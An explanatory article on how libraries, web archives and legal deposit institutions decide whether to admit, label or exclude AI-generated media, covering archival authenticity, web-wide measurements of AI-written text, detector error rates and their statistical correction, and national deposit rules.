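# How libraries and archives decide whether to admit, label or exclude synthetic media

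## What counts as synthetic media, and at what points does a collection decide about it?

Synthetic media are texts, images, sound recordings and videos that an AI model generated, wholly or in part. They now reach national and public libraries, web archives, museums, records archives, and the stock agencies that license pictures to publishers and advertisers. Some of these institutions admit the material, some admit it with a label, and some refuse it. The decision involves several smaller choices, which different staff make at different times. A sensible answer to each depends on what the AI did and what the collection is for.

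### What the AI did

Rules about "AI content" often lump together four cases:

1. A wholly generated work. Somebody types a prompt and a model produces the text, picture or recording, with very little human making in it.
2. An AI-assisted work. A person makes the thing and uses AI for part of the job, such as editing, translation or illustration.
3. An older record that someone has altered with AI. The usual operations are upscaling (raising the resolution, with the model filling in detail that the original never held), colourising, and cleaning away noise or scratches.
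4. An AI-written description of something people made. Nobody has touched the photograph or letter itself, but a model wrote the caption, summary or transcript that sits beside it.

These raise different concerns. With a generated work, a collection has to decide whether it wants the work. With an altered record, the original often survives somewhere, but people may be unable to tell the altered copy from it. An AI-written description leaves the item itself unchanged, and any mistakes are in the text readers use to find and understand it. A library that announces "we do not accept AI content" has probably considered only generated works. Read literally, its rule would also exclude a photograph from 1910 if the donor had sharpened the scan with AI.

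Rulebooks draw the line between generated and assisted works in different places. Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations. Its *Content Guidelines* classify content that an AI tool created as generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the author created the content and used AI to refine it, check it or brainstorm, it counts as assisted, and the author need not disclose it. IFLS's *AI in Library Collections*, guidance from a library system in Wisconsin, uses similar wording but classifies an audiobook written by a human and voiced by AI as "AI-assisted", even though a model generated all the audio.

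The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of a voluntary code on labelling, separated "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The AI-assisted category included face replacement, the removal of objects from pictures, and AI summaries of human writing, where these related to deepfakes or to texts on matters of public interest. The draft called for a label on such content, whereas Amazon does not require authors to disclose content it considers "AI-assisted". The second draft dropped the distinction, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). A cataloguer who copies "AI-assisted" from a publisher's form into a record therefore adds little information unless the record also names the definition the publisher used.

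Altered records are also hard to classify. Since August 2026, EU law has required the companies behind generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output, with an exemption for "standard editing". Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's table of the Commission's final guidelines, lists sharpening, removing dust spots and converting a black-and-white photo to colour as exempt. Another row of the same table lists black-and-white conversion and translation as not exempt. That row may reflect the earlier draft, which the law firm Covington reported as treating colourising and translation as substantive changes that needed a mark. Faegre Drinker, another firm, reports that the final text exempts translations. (Amazon, by contrast, counts an AI translation as AI-generated.) Either way, the exemption is a poor guide for an archive, because it depends on whether an edit changes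 the content's meaning or style for the people who will see it. A historian of uniforms would have the narrower concern that the model guessed the colour of a coat.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the EU guidelines exempt short outputs such as captions and alt-text (the text that screen readers speak in place of a picture), so AI-written descriptions can arrive unmarked. The library then has to record AI's role itself. MARC, the format in which most libraries store catalogue records, has a field for this, according to *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a report from a working group led by the Library of Congress.

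### What archivists mean by authentic

Archivists had a vocabulary for doubtful material long before generative AI, and most of the later arguments depend on it.

Appraisal, in the sense used here, is the judgement of whether material is worth keeping. According to the dictionary of the Society of American Archivists, it can happen before a donation, at the moment of transfer or afterwards, and at any scale from a whole collection to a single item. The grounds include where the records came from, how complete they are, and what it would cost to preserve them. The archivist F. Gerald Ham, quoted in the dictionary, adds a comparison with parallel sources. That comparison is especially important for generated material, because a model can produce a thousand near-identical books in an afternoon, and the later ones add almost nothing to the first.

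Provenance is the documented history of an item. In the Society of American Archivists' dictionary, the word covers both the person or body that created or received the records and the later history of their custody and ownership. That later history includes the chain of custody, the succession of people and offices who have held the material since its creation. Hilary Jenkinson, the English archivist whose 1937 manual Murray and Sternfeld quote, thought an unbroken chain critical because each holder had a duty to keep outside influences away from the records; the Society's *chain of custody* entry summarises the argument. Chains do break in practice, and staff at the US National Archives record breaks that may affect a record's authenticity in a catalogue field called the *Custodial History Note*.

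Fixity is evidence that a file's bits have not changed. The usual tool is a checksum, a short string of characters that a program computes from the whole file. Changing one pixel produces a completely different checksum, but the checksum doesn't show where the change is. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *Fixity*, a chapter of a widely used handbook, recommends checking a file against its checksum at ingest, when a collection takes in an item and becomes responsible for it. If the supplier sent no checksum, the archive makes one then. When staff later convert the file to a newer format, the old checksum no longer matches and they have to compute another.

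Checksums, custody records and signed statements of origin don't establish whether a picture is real. A checksum can show that a file hasn't changed since the archive computed it, even if the file is a deepfake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, observes that a wholly synthetic file can have a perfectly coherent history of upload and preservation. A signed statement of origin inside the file can't prove that the event in the picture took place.

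In archives, an item is authentic if it is what it is said to be. The Society of American Archivists' *authenticity* entry adds that an authentic record need not have reliable contents. *The logic of archival authenticity* explains that ISO 15489, the international standard on records management, also separates reliability, which concerns whether a record's statements are accurate, from authenticity, which concerns its origin. For example, the minutes of a meeting at which a minister lied are authentic if the clerk took them down that day. Murray and Sternfeld apply this distinction to digital collections and leave the truth of the content to researchers and subject experts.

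Some people use the word more broadly. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti, quoted in the Society's dictionary, distinguishes documents that are authentic in form (written according to the practice of their time and place, and signed by someone competent to do so) from "historically authentic" ones, which attest to events that actually took place. The minister's false statement is authentic in form but not historically authentic. When a curator and a journalist disagree about whether an archive may hold "inauthentic" AI images, they may well be using the word in these two different senses.

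Clifford Lynch, quoted in the same entry, noted that a test of authenticity can only check a specific claim, such as "X wrote this". Suppose a news site publishes a generated picture of a flooded railway station on 4 May, and no flood happened. That evening a web crawler (a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds) saves the page. The claim that a camera recorded the flood is false, but the archived copy is an authentic record of what the site showed its readers on 4 May. An archivist who deletes the picture for being fake also deletes the evidence that the site misled people. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reaches much the same position from the technical side, arguing that the visible image reveals only part of its history, so each claim about that history needs its own evidence.

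Two cases from Murray and Sternfeld show that the effect of AI content on an item's value depends on what the item is claimed to be. In one, an archive receives a photojournalist's pictures of a newsworthy event. An AI edit that distorts what happened ruins them, because their value depends on the claim that the camera recorded what is shown. In the other, a special collections library receives a novelist's chatbot transcripts. Although a model wrote perhaps half the words, the transcripts are still an authentic record of how the novelist worked, provided nobody has tampered with them since.

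### What the collection is for

The Society of American Archivists reproduces a passage in which Ham described archival selection as serving an institution's legal mandate or its other goals in acquiring material. Those goals differ so much that two institutions can rightly make opposite decisions about the same item.

Legal deposit laws require publishers to give copies of their publications to a national library, or let the library collect them. The aim is completeness, so the library wants a book because somebody published it, largely regardless of its quality. Web archives often have the same aim, within the limits of what a crawl can reach. Public libraries select for their readers, with a fixed budget and limited shelf space, and have always turned away most of what publishers produce. Museums look for significance, so a museum might want one generated image because of who made it or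 what happened when it appeared, but not want thousands of others.

A records archive keeps evidence of what an organisation did. One archivist in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary puts the organisation's own needs first and later generations' need to understand it second. On that view, a ministry leaflet containing a generated picture belongs in the archive for the same reason as any other leaflet. A stock agency exists to sell licences, so it considers whether it can promise customers that they may use a picture and whether they will pay for it.

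### A picture book, from offer to removal

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, someone prompts one model for a story about a hedgehog, prompts another for thirty pictures, and sells the book through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing under a made-up author's name. The book is wholly generated by any definition.

The first decision comes when the book is on offer. The publisher must declare the AI text and pictures to Amazon, but the guidelines don't commit Amazon to passing the declaration on to libraries. Librarians who buy through a wholesaler may be no better informed. In the chat of a January 2026 webinar published by the library training site WebJunction (2026), participants knew of no filter for AI titles at Ingram, a large American book wholesaler. One participant who suspected that a particular book used AI could not find any note of it in Ingram's display. Only a handful of people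 commented, though they were the people doing the buying. A selector who doesn't know about the AI buys a book about hedgehogs without deciding whether to admit synthetic media. At a legal deposit library, the law largely determines whether the book is admitted.

The next step is ingest, when the library stores the file, computes or checks its checksum, and records who supplied it. This is also a good time to ask the publisher what the AI did, since they may still remember which tools they used. Murray and Sternfeld point out that it is often impossible to recreate a model's exact output, so the library can't count on rerunning the prompts later to find out.

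Next, a cataloguer has to describe the book, whose cover names an author who does not exist. The cataloguer can transcribe that name, add a note about AI, or look for the person who typed the prompts. The note might be based on the publisher's declaration or only on a librarian's hunch, and a careful cataloguer would record which. If the library uses a model to write the summary, readers could not tell from a single "AI" label whether it referred to the book or the summary.

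Display is a separate decision. A library can hold the file and leave it out of public search, show it only in a reading room, or put a printed copy in the children's section with a sticker on the spine. European law probably won't determine which option it chooses. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the duty to label falls on "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, and covers deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The law firm William Fry interprets "deployer" as generally excluding an institution that only passes on other people's AI content and has no authority over the system that made it. A cartoon hedgehog is also not a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for a real one.

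Viewing and reuse are also separate decisions. The library might show the book on screen but refuse downloads, or allow downloads but keep the book out of datasets for training AI models. The *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), which concerns requests to train AI on unique collections such as manuscripts and donors' papers, calls such training "a disposition decision, not an access decision". Archivists use "disposition" to mean what finally happens to a record, and the statement's reasoning is that a model absorbs the material irreversibly and cuts it off from its provenance. With the hedgehog book, the objection may instead come from whoever trains the model, who may not want machine-made text in the dataset. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*, by Potter, Brador and Murray, reports that a Library of Congress working group has asked whether provenance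 data could limit access to training datasets according to whether people, AI or both made the contents.

Removal can come years later, when a parent complains or a cataloguer notices that a hedgehog in a picture book has five legs. The library can delete the file, or hide the page and keep the master copy, and in either case it can leave a catalogue entry to show that it once held the book. It can also keep the book and correct the record. Under the IFLS procedure, central staff investigate a reported title and may make a recommendation, but the library that owns the copy decides whether to keep it. If the library keeps it and the staff think AI content is likely, they flag the suspicion in the catalogue. Two neighbouring libraries in the same system could therefore make different decisions about the same book.

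## How much AI-generated material reaches collections, and can staff recognise it?

When a publisher hasn't declared any AI use, staff have to judge from the item itself whether AI was used. They also need to know roughly how common AI material is, because that affects how likely they are to be right when they suspect a book. The largest counts so far cover web pages, so they apply directly to web archives but only loosely to libraries that buy books.

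### Three measurements of the web

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied pages new to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. Two of the four authors work at the Internet Archive. For each of the 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to draw 10,000 addresses that the archive had first captured that month, with at most one from any site. They kept the English pages, took the longest paragraph of each, and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. They ran the remaining paragraphs through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that estimates from a text's content whether it is AI-generated, AI-assisted or human-written.

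The share of newly captured sites that were AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to roughly 35% by mid-2025. Root-Nation's *Is the Dead Internet Theory becoming a reality?*, a press account of the study, gives 35.3% for May 2025, with wholly generated sites making up 17.6% of the total. Dolezal and colleagues call these sites "newly published", but the date of a first capture only shows when a crawler found the page, which may already have been online for years. This hardly matters to a web archive, which needs to know what arrived that month. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that Maty Bohacek, a co-author, said the team is working with the Internet Archive on a continuous version of the count.

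The second count, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, draws on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) using Open Pangram, a free model from the company behind Pangram v3, and counted any page scoring 0.2 or more as showing significant signs of AI writing or editing. In July 2026, 10% of the pages met that threshold. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random subset, so the 35% may not hold for new pages without dates.

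Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, also used Common Crawl, but they included every language and drew 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. A simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the web's best-connected sites, so they sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank (a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking in). They sampled every tier and reweighted the results to match the whole crawl. They ran two detectors and corrected statistically for the errors of both. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

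All three studies depend heavily on detectors from one company, Pangram, so they probably miss or misjudge some of the same material, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Pangram also gave research credits or a grant to the Dolezal and Visokay teams. Both teams state that the company did not influence the research.

### Why the answers run from 10% to 35%

| Study | Pages counted | Headline share | Includes AI-edited text? | Corrected for detector errors? |
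|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, new to the archive, by mid-2025 | About 35% | Yes | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new, July 2026 | 10% | Yes | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | About 24% | Yes | Yes |

The AI-written share depends heavily on the age of the pages counted, because much of the web predates ChatGPT. In Pew's July 2026 sample, the share was 10% overall but 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The firm Graphite counted only new articles and got a higher figure. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), Graphite found that the AI share of new articles reached 48% in the second year after ChatGPT's launch and has stayed around 50% since about January 2025. Even with that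 plateau, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising if half of each month's new articles are AI-written and most existing pages are not.

All three headline figures include pages that a person wrote and AI revised. Leaving those pages out halves the share of new sites, according to Root-Nation's figures. A collection whose rule covers only wholly generated works should use the lower figure for planning.

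A raw count of flagged pages also differs from a corrected estimate because it includes some human-written pages flagged by mistake and leaves out AI-generated pages that the detector missed. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, when almost no pages were AI-generated.

The gap between Pew's and Visokay's estimates is hard to explain fully. For pages only in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%, using the same detector model on the same archive a month later. Some of the gap comes from which pages were counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little main text, such as menus and login screens, which removed about 42% of captures, and AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. They calculate that without this filter the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. They describe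 this range as bracketing Pew's figure, but 10% lies below it. The two teams also set different cut-off scores, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

The narrow interval around 23.6% also understates the uncertainty. When a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2021, either AI text has spread or the detector has become worse at recognising human writing, and the data can't fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and different versions of their model with that assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot where the false-alarm rate could keep changing, the final figure ranged from 9% to 22%. The differences between kinds of site are more certain than the overall level.

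### What different collections can expect

A web archive's share of AI text depends on which sites it crawls. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated the share at 29.5% for .com pages, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found much lower shares but a similar pattern, with about 9% on .com, 4.6% on .org and around 1% on both .edu and .gov.

The estimated AI-generated share also varied with how well linked sites were, from 11.6% in the best-connected tier, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, to 27.5% in the least-connected. The two lowest tiers, which include sites such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, account for about four-fifths of the overall growth since December 2021. A national library that selects ministries, universities and large newspapers would expect a much lower share than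 one that crawls every site in its country, because it collects far fewer of these small sites.

The estimate for pages with no English was 17.0%, but it is the least reliable in the study. In tests, Open Pangram recognised only 36% of non-English AI text, and the test material came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that appeared in none of the test sets. The tests included German and Russian but not French, Dutch, Japanese or Spanish, so a library in Madrid or Tokyo shouldn't assume the 17% applies to its own collection.

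Visokay and colleagues cite a more direct count for newspapers, an audit by Russell and colleagues (2026) of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American papers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed AI use, mostly in small local papers. None of the three web studies covers books. A public library could get a better figure by running a detector on a sample of the titles it is offered and correcting for the detector's mistakes.

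### From flags to a true share

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items it flags, and specificity is the share of human-made items it does not flag.

Suppose a library is offered 1,000 titles, of which 50 are AI-written, and it uses a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The detector flags 45 of the 50 AI-written titles and misses five. It also wrongly flags 19 of the 950 human-written titles (2%). In total it flags 64 titles, or 6.4%, although only 5% are AI-written.

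The library doesn't know the true share, but it can work backwards from the flags, which come from two places:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the library's numbers, this is (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.044 / 0.88, which is 5%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. The model that Visokay and colleagues built is related but more elaborate, because its error rates vary with things like language and type of site and are themselves uncertain. In a real batch the counts would vary by chance, so the estimate would be near 5% but rarely exactly 5%.

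The correction works only if the error rates fit the material being checked, and rates measured on a benchmark (a standard test set) often don't. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in an English test set. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

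An error like that would change the library's estimate a lot. With the same 64 flags and 90% sensitivity, a library that assumes 99% specificity would estimate the true share at 6.1%, but the estimate should be 2.2% if the specificity is really 95.5%.

A library can measure a detector's specificity by running it on older books from its own collection. Capable language models were barely in use before 2022, so nearly any flag on a book published before then is a false alarm, and a few thousand older books of the same kinds would give a usable false-alarm rate. Visokay and colleagues did essentially this with 30 early crawls. To measure sensitivity, the library also needs texts that it knows to be AI-written, preferably from recent models and in the genres it buys. Human prose may also have changed since 2022, partly because people who use chatbots start to write like them, and that would make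 the rate from older books slightly inaccurate.

### What a flag on one book is worth

A library can estimate how much of its collection is AI-generated without knowing which flags are wrong, but it does need to know that when deciding whether to reject a particular book. In the example, 19 of the 64 flagged titles are by human authors, so a library that rejected every flagged title would be wrong in 30% of those cases and would still admit five AI-generated titles.

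That 30% depends on how many of the titles are AI-written. If only 10 of the 1,000 were, the same detector would flag nine of them along with about 20 human books, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. If 350 were, it would flag 315 of them and 13 human books, and only 4% of its flags would be wrong. A selector should therefore give a flag much less weight on a book from a publisher that rarely publishes AI work than on one from a batch of anonymous self-published ebooks.

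The best commercial detectors now score far above 98% specificity in tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and neither misclassified any. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. At that rate, checking 950 human-written books would usually produce no false flags. These results weaken the common argument that detectors are too unreliable to use. A flag from such a detector is a strong reason to question the publisher.

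These test results still aren't enough to settle who wrote a particular book. Zero errors in 200 texts is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean 14 wrong flags in 950 books. The 20,100 web pages are much stronger evidence, but they date from before 2022, and today's novels and picture books may be different. Some detectors also do much worse outside the test sets. Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, caught 36% to 73% of the English AI-involved texts in the test sets that Visokay and colleagues used to set its error rates. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram had flagged.

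Even two detection models from one company can disagree about individual pages. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and they agreed on 96%. High agreement was expected because most of the pages were plainly human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61. If the two models flagged similar numbers of pages as AI-generated, each classified as human more than a third of the pages the other flagged. Bestvater and colleagues could still track the overall share of AI-generated pages because many of these disagreements cancel out in the total, but that does not help a misclassified page's author.

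Adding a second detector is of limited help. Open Pangram and Binoculars made nearly unrelated mistakes on human-written pages, so requiring both to flag a page would have cut false alarms to about 0.3%. But Binoculars flags few of the recent pages that Open Pangram flags, so this rule would also miss most of the AI text. Pangram 4 is far more sensitive, but it tends to miss the same AI texts as Open Pangram, so its agreement adds less evidence than an independent detector's would.

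In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing was awarded, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The organisers put the story under review, and its author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who described the case before the review had reached a conclusion, warn against treating a detector's output as proof of authorship. The report did give the organisers a good reason to ask for drafts and notes, which could settle the matter. A library with similar doubts about a book can ask the publisher for the same evidence.

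### Mixed and short texts

Detectors also can't reliably distinguish AI-assisted from AI-generated work, a distinction that matters to many collections. Visokay and colleagues tested them on essays and scientific texts for which researchers had recorded how much of the wording a model produced. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI-written, while the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than a quarter AI-written. A library using detectors to enforce a rule against "AI-generated" books would therefore admit some that were mostly AI-written or reject some whose writers had used AI only to polish a few paragraphs, depending on the detector.

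The finished text may not show whether a book was AI-generated. Amazon distinguishes AI-generated from AI-assisted books by whether a model or a person wrote the first version, and the two processes could produce very similar prose.

Short texts are a more basic obstacle to detection. When Dolezal and colleagues tested Binoculars on passages of up to ten words, it caught about 62% of the AI ones and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. Between 11 and 50 words it caught 97%, but still wrongly flagged 18%. Pangram v3 was more accurate on short passages and made no errors on texts longer than 50 words. Open Pangram requires at least 50 words. Most captions are shorter than that, so a detector is little use for checking whether a model wrote the descriptions in a donated photograph collection. The hedgehog picture book might just reach the minimum if someone typed out all its pages as one text,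 but most of the book is pictures.

### Pictures, sound and video

The three web studies measured only text. Dolezal and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey, write that researchers have generally believed that detection is more accurate for images and video than for text. They also call for web-wide counts of AI images, which they consider a more direct threat to visual evidence.

The correction formula applies to photographs as well as books, but a museum or picture library would need to know how often a detector errs on the kinds of pictures it holds. A general belief about the detector's accuracy isn't much help. A photo archive can again use its older holdings to find the false-alarm rate. It would have to include scans sharpened or colourised with AI, and decide beforehand whether a flag on one of those counts as a mistake. A detector might correctly flag a 1910 portrait because a model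 supplied some of the detail, but a curator would be wrong to conclude that the sitter never existed. The same approach would work for oral history recordings, where AI noise removal raises a similar difficulty.

### Can people tell?

Some people can recognise AI-generated text, according to research. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites made up mostly of machine-written text, cites a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer that reports in its title that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing are accurate and robust detectors of AI text. But Dolezal and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2024, describe AI text as indistinguishable from human writing. Both can be right if the skill comes with practice. In that case, a library's best judge may be a colleague who uses chatbots every day, even if others have more experience buying books.

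Habits of style are a poor substitute for that experience. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026 and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction nearly tripled. Both were still rare in early 2026, when em dashes appeared about once every 900 words and the "not just" construction about once every 4,000. Such changes are easy to see across half a million pages, but one em dash on a single page is very weak evidence of AI writing, because plenty of human writers like them.

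Some public libraries give their selectors checklists of warning signs, but as with software, even a low error rate leads to false suspicions. A selector who correctly clears 98% of human-written books would still wrongly suspect 19 authors in the batch of 1,000. Few selectors know their own error rate, but a library could easily measure it by giving staff a mix of pages without covers, some from books published before 2022 and some newly generated with AI by a colleague, and counting the mistakes.

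## Why do web archives and legal deposit libraries keep AI-generated material?

Most web archives and legal deposit libraries never judge whether a person wrote what they collect, although a librarian who buys books can at least try to. Their rules depend on where something was published and who published it, so they admit a chatbot's article about dripping taps on the same terms as a plumber's.

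### How a crawl chooses pages

A domain crawl tries to copy every site in one country's part of the web, such as every address ending in .au. Staff give the crawler a list of seeds, the addresses it visits first. The crawler saves each page, collects its links, and checks each link against the scope, the rules about which addresses belong in the crawl. A typical scope would include anything under .au, plus images and style files stored elsewhere if an Australian page needs them to display properly. Links within scope join a queue, and the crawler works through it until the queue is empty or the crawl reaches a limit.

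Archives usually cap the number of files, or the amount of data, they collect from each site. They need a cap because some sites can generate pages endlessly. An events calendar with a "next month" button, for example, can produce a new page each time a crawler follows the link. Staff also decide how often to repeat the crawl.

Crawler settings select pages by address, size and date. A web address doesn't show who wrote the page, and the crawler can save a page without analysing its text. An archive could run an AI detector afterwards, but it would then have to decide whether to delete pages it already holds, and some of the flagged pages would be human work.

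Size limits keep many AI-generated pages out of an archive, though that isn't their purpose. With a limit of 10,000 files per site, a crawler would leave out at least 95% of a content farm's 200,000 generated pages but save all of a 300-page blog. It would also leave out most of the pages on a large newspaper's site.

The National Library of Australia's *Archived websites* (2025) describes the several kinds of crawl that make up its web archive. An annual harvest of the .au domain, in which nobody looks at the pages individually, supplies more than 80% of the Australian Web Archive. The library also copies Commonwealth Government sites several times a year. For a third collection, PANDORA, which dates from 1996, librarians choose sites by theme or event, such as an election campaign, and could take authorship into account.

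### Chatbot phrases in the Australian archive

The Australian news site Crikey reported that searches in 2024 of Trove, the National Library of Australia's public search service, found phrases typical of chatbots on hundreds of archived pages. The best known is "as an AI language model", which chatbots used to put before a refusal or caveat, and which some people pasted onto their websites with the rest of the answer. The library responded that it collects "without making any judgement on content".

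A phrase search is a poor way to count AI pages. It finds only those whose publishers left chatbot phrases in the text, and it also picks up human articles that quote chatbots. The true number is probably far higher than a few hundred, given how much AI text the detector studies found on the live web. Still, the search shows that the annual harvest was collecting generated pages and that any reader of Trove could come across them unlabelled.

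Crikey described the archive's harvest as biannual and dated the archive to 1995, but the library says its domain harvest is annual and gives the date as 1996. Crikey's totals for pages and storage also look wrong and need checking with the library before anyone repeats them. A simple test for such figures is to divide the storage by the number of files. The *Charte documentaire 2025* (2025), the collecting policy of the French national library, the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF), reports 54.3 billion files and 2,000 terabytes for its web archives. That is about 37 kilobytes per file, a plausible average for a mixture of web pages, small images and scripts. If a press figure works out at a few bytes per file, or at many megabytes, someone has probably mixed up the units or counted whole sites as pages.

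The library's answer to Crikey reasonably explains why it admits the pages but leaves open how to describe them. The National Library of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which the library's council approved in February 2025, goes a little further. Most of it concerns the library's own use of AI, but in a passage on transparency, the library extends its policy of "signposting" AI to the curation of content, including websites, that people created with AI tools. It also promises to "continue to investigate opportunities to expose contextual information regarding AI generated content".

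In this passage, the library promises to look into the matter, but it sets no date or method and doesn't commit to labelling any particular page. The library also concedes that it may be unable to identify every use of AI, which suggests that a general notice on the web archive is more likely than a label on each page. A general notice would be accurate and take little work, but readers would learn very little from it about the page they are viewing.

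Context could be important even to a library that collects impartially. In the framework, the library also acknowledges First Nations Australians' concerns about generated content that mimics Indigenous knowledge without cultural authority. A reader who finds such content in the national collection may mistake an invented story for a community's real tradition.

### What the deposit rules require

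The rules and policies of four European libraries suggest that legal deposit doesn't require a work to have a human author, so it can include machine-made works.

Germany's legal deposit rules are the most explicit. According to the German National Library's summary of the law, any company, institution or person based in Germany must deposit a work if they have the right to distribute it or make it available to the public. This includes self-publishers. Two of the library's managers, Constanze Schumann and Dorothea Zechmann, add in *Das Magazin der Republik* (2026), a Politik & Kultur dossier on the library, that it makes no difference whether a work comes from a publishing house, a club or a private individual, or whether it has an ISBN. The library collects "wertfrei", meaning without judging a work's value.

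If the person who prompted the hedgehog picture book lived in Germany, they would almost certainly have to deposit it. The test in the summary is only whether someone has the right to distribute the work. A self-publisher who may lawfully sell a book seems to meet it, even though a wholly generated book may have no copyright, which would leave nobody with an exclusive right to distribute it. The library normally takes print-on-demand books as digital files, but expects two printed copies once the print run reaches 25. The summary doesn't mention any requirement to declare AI use, so the library could receive the book without any sign of how it was made.

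Germany's national library harvests only selected websites, so a generated German novel is much more likely to enter the national collection than a generated German web page. In Australia, the annual harvest collects generated web pages by default.

In France, the BnF's charter describes legal deposit as a mirror of the nation's publishing, "de son originalité et aussi de ses faiblesses" (its originality and also its weaknesses). Its guiding principles make the library responsible for documents published, printed or imported in France, with no condition about who or what wrote them. A large number of poor AI-generated books would be a weakness of French publishing, so on this principle the library should hold evidence of them. Many of these books may not be reaching the library yet. A 2021 law required the deposit of digital publications, but it still needed a decree to take effect when the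 BnF wrote the charter. Legal deposit has covered the French web since 2006.

Finland's National Library and publishers share a duty to preserve all Finnish publications, including online material, as Minna Karvonen explains in *Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), published by the Conference of European National Librarians. She doesn't mention authorship in describing this duty.

In Britain, the Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003 requires the person who publishes a work to deposit a copy. The UK Web Archive, which the British Library helps to run, is selective and relies on nominations from subject specialists and other outside experts. Its priorities include sites of research value and sites that "demonstrate innovative use of the web" (Byrne, 2026, *IIPC Web Archiving Conference 2026 report from the UK Web Archive*). An AI-generated site could qualify on either ground, but somebody would have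 to nominate it, which keeps out most spam without any rule about AI.

None of these collecting duties mentions AI-generated works. Since the duties depend on publication, the natural reading is that they cover AI works. But without an explicit rule, libraries have no agreed way to ask publishers about AI, or to respond if someone deposits 5,000 slightly different colouring books. Germany could address this in the reform of the library's law that its government has begun. Schumann and Zechmann say the wording from 2006 could not take full account of later changes in publishing, such as just-in-time production, but they don't list generative AI among those changes.

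### Recording chatbots on purpose

Some archives want to preserve AI output itself. Many people now get their news from a chatbot or from the AI summary above a page of search results, and neither leaves a page for an ordinary crawler to find. The Internet Archive is experimenting with ways to capture these outputs, according to a November 2025 CNN profile quoted in Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content (Including Google's AI Overviews)*. Each day, its staff write hundreds of questions and prompts based on the news, submit them to the AI systems, and record both the queries and the outputs. The captures include ChatGPT answers and Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews.

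Saving the prompt is essential. An answer that begins "Yes, there is some evidence for that" is useless without the question, and a leading question can produce a claim that a neutral one would not. A capture that includes the prompt, the date and the name of the system is good evidence of how that system answered that request on that day.

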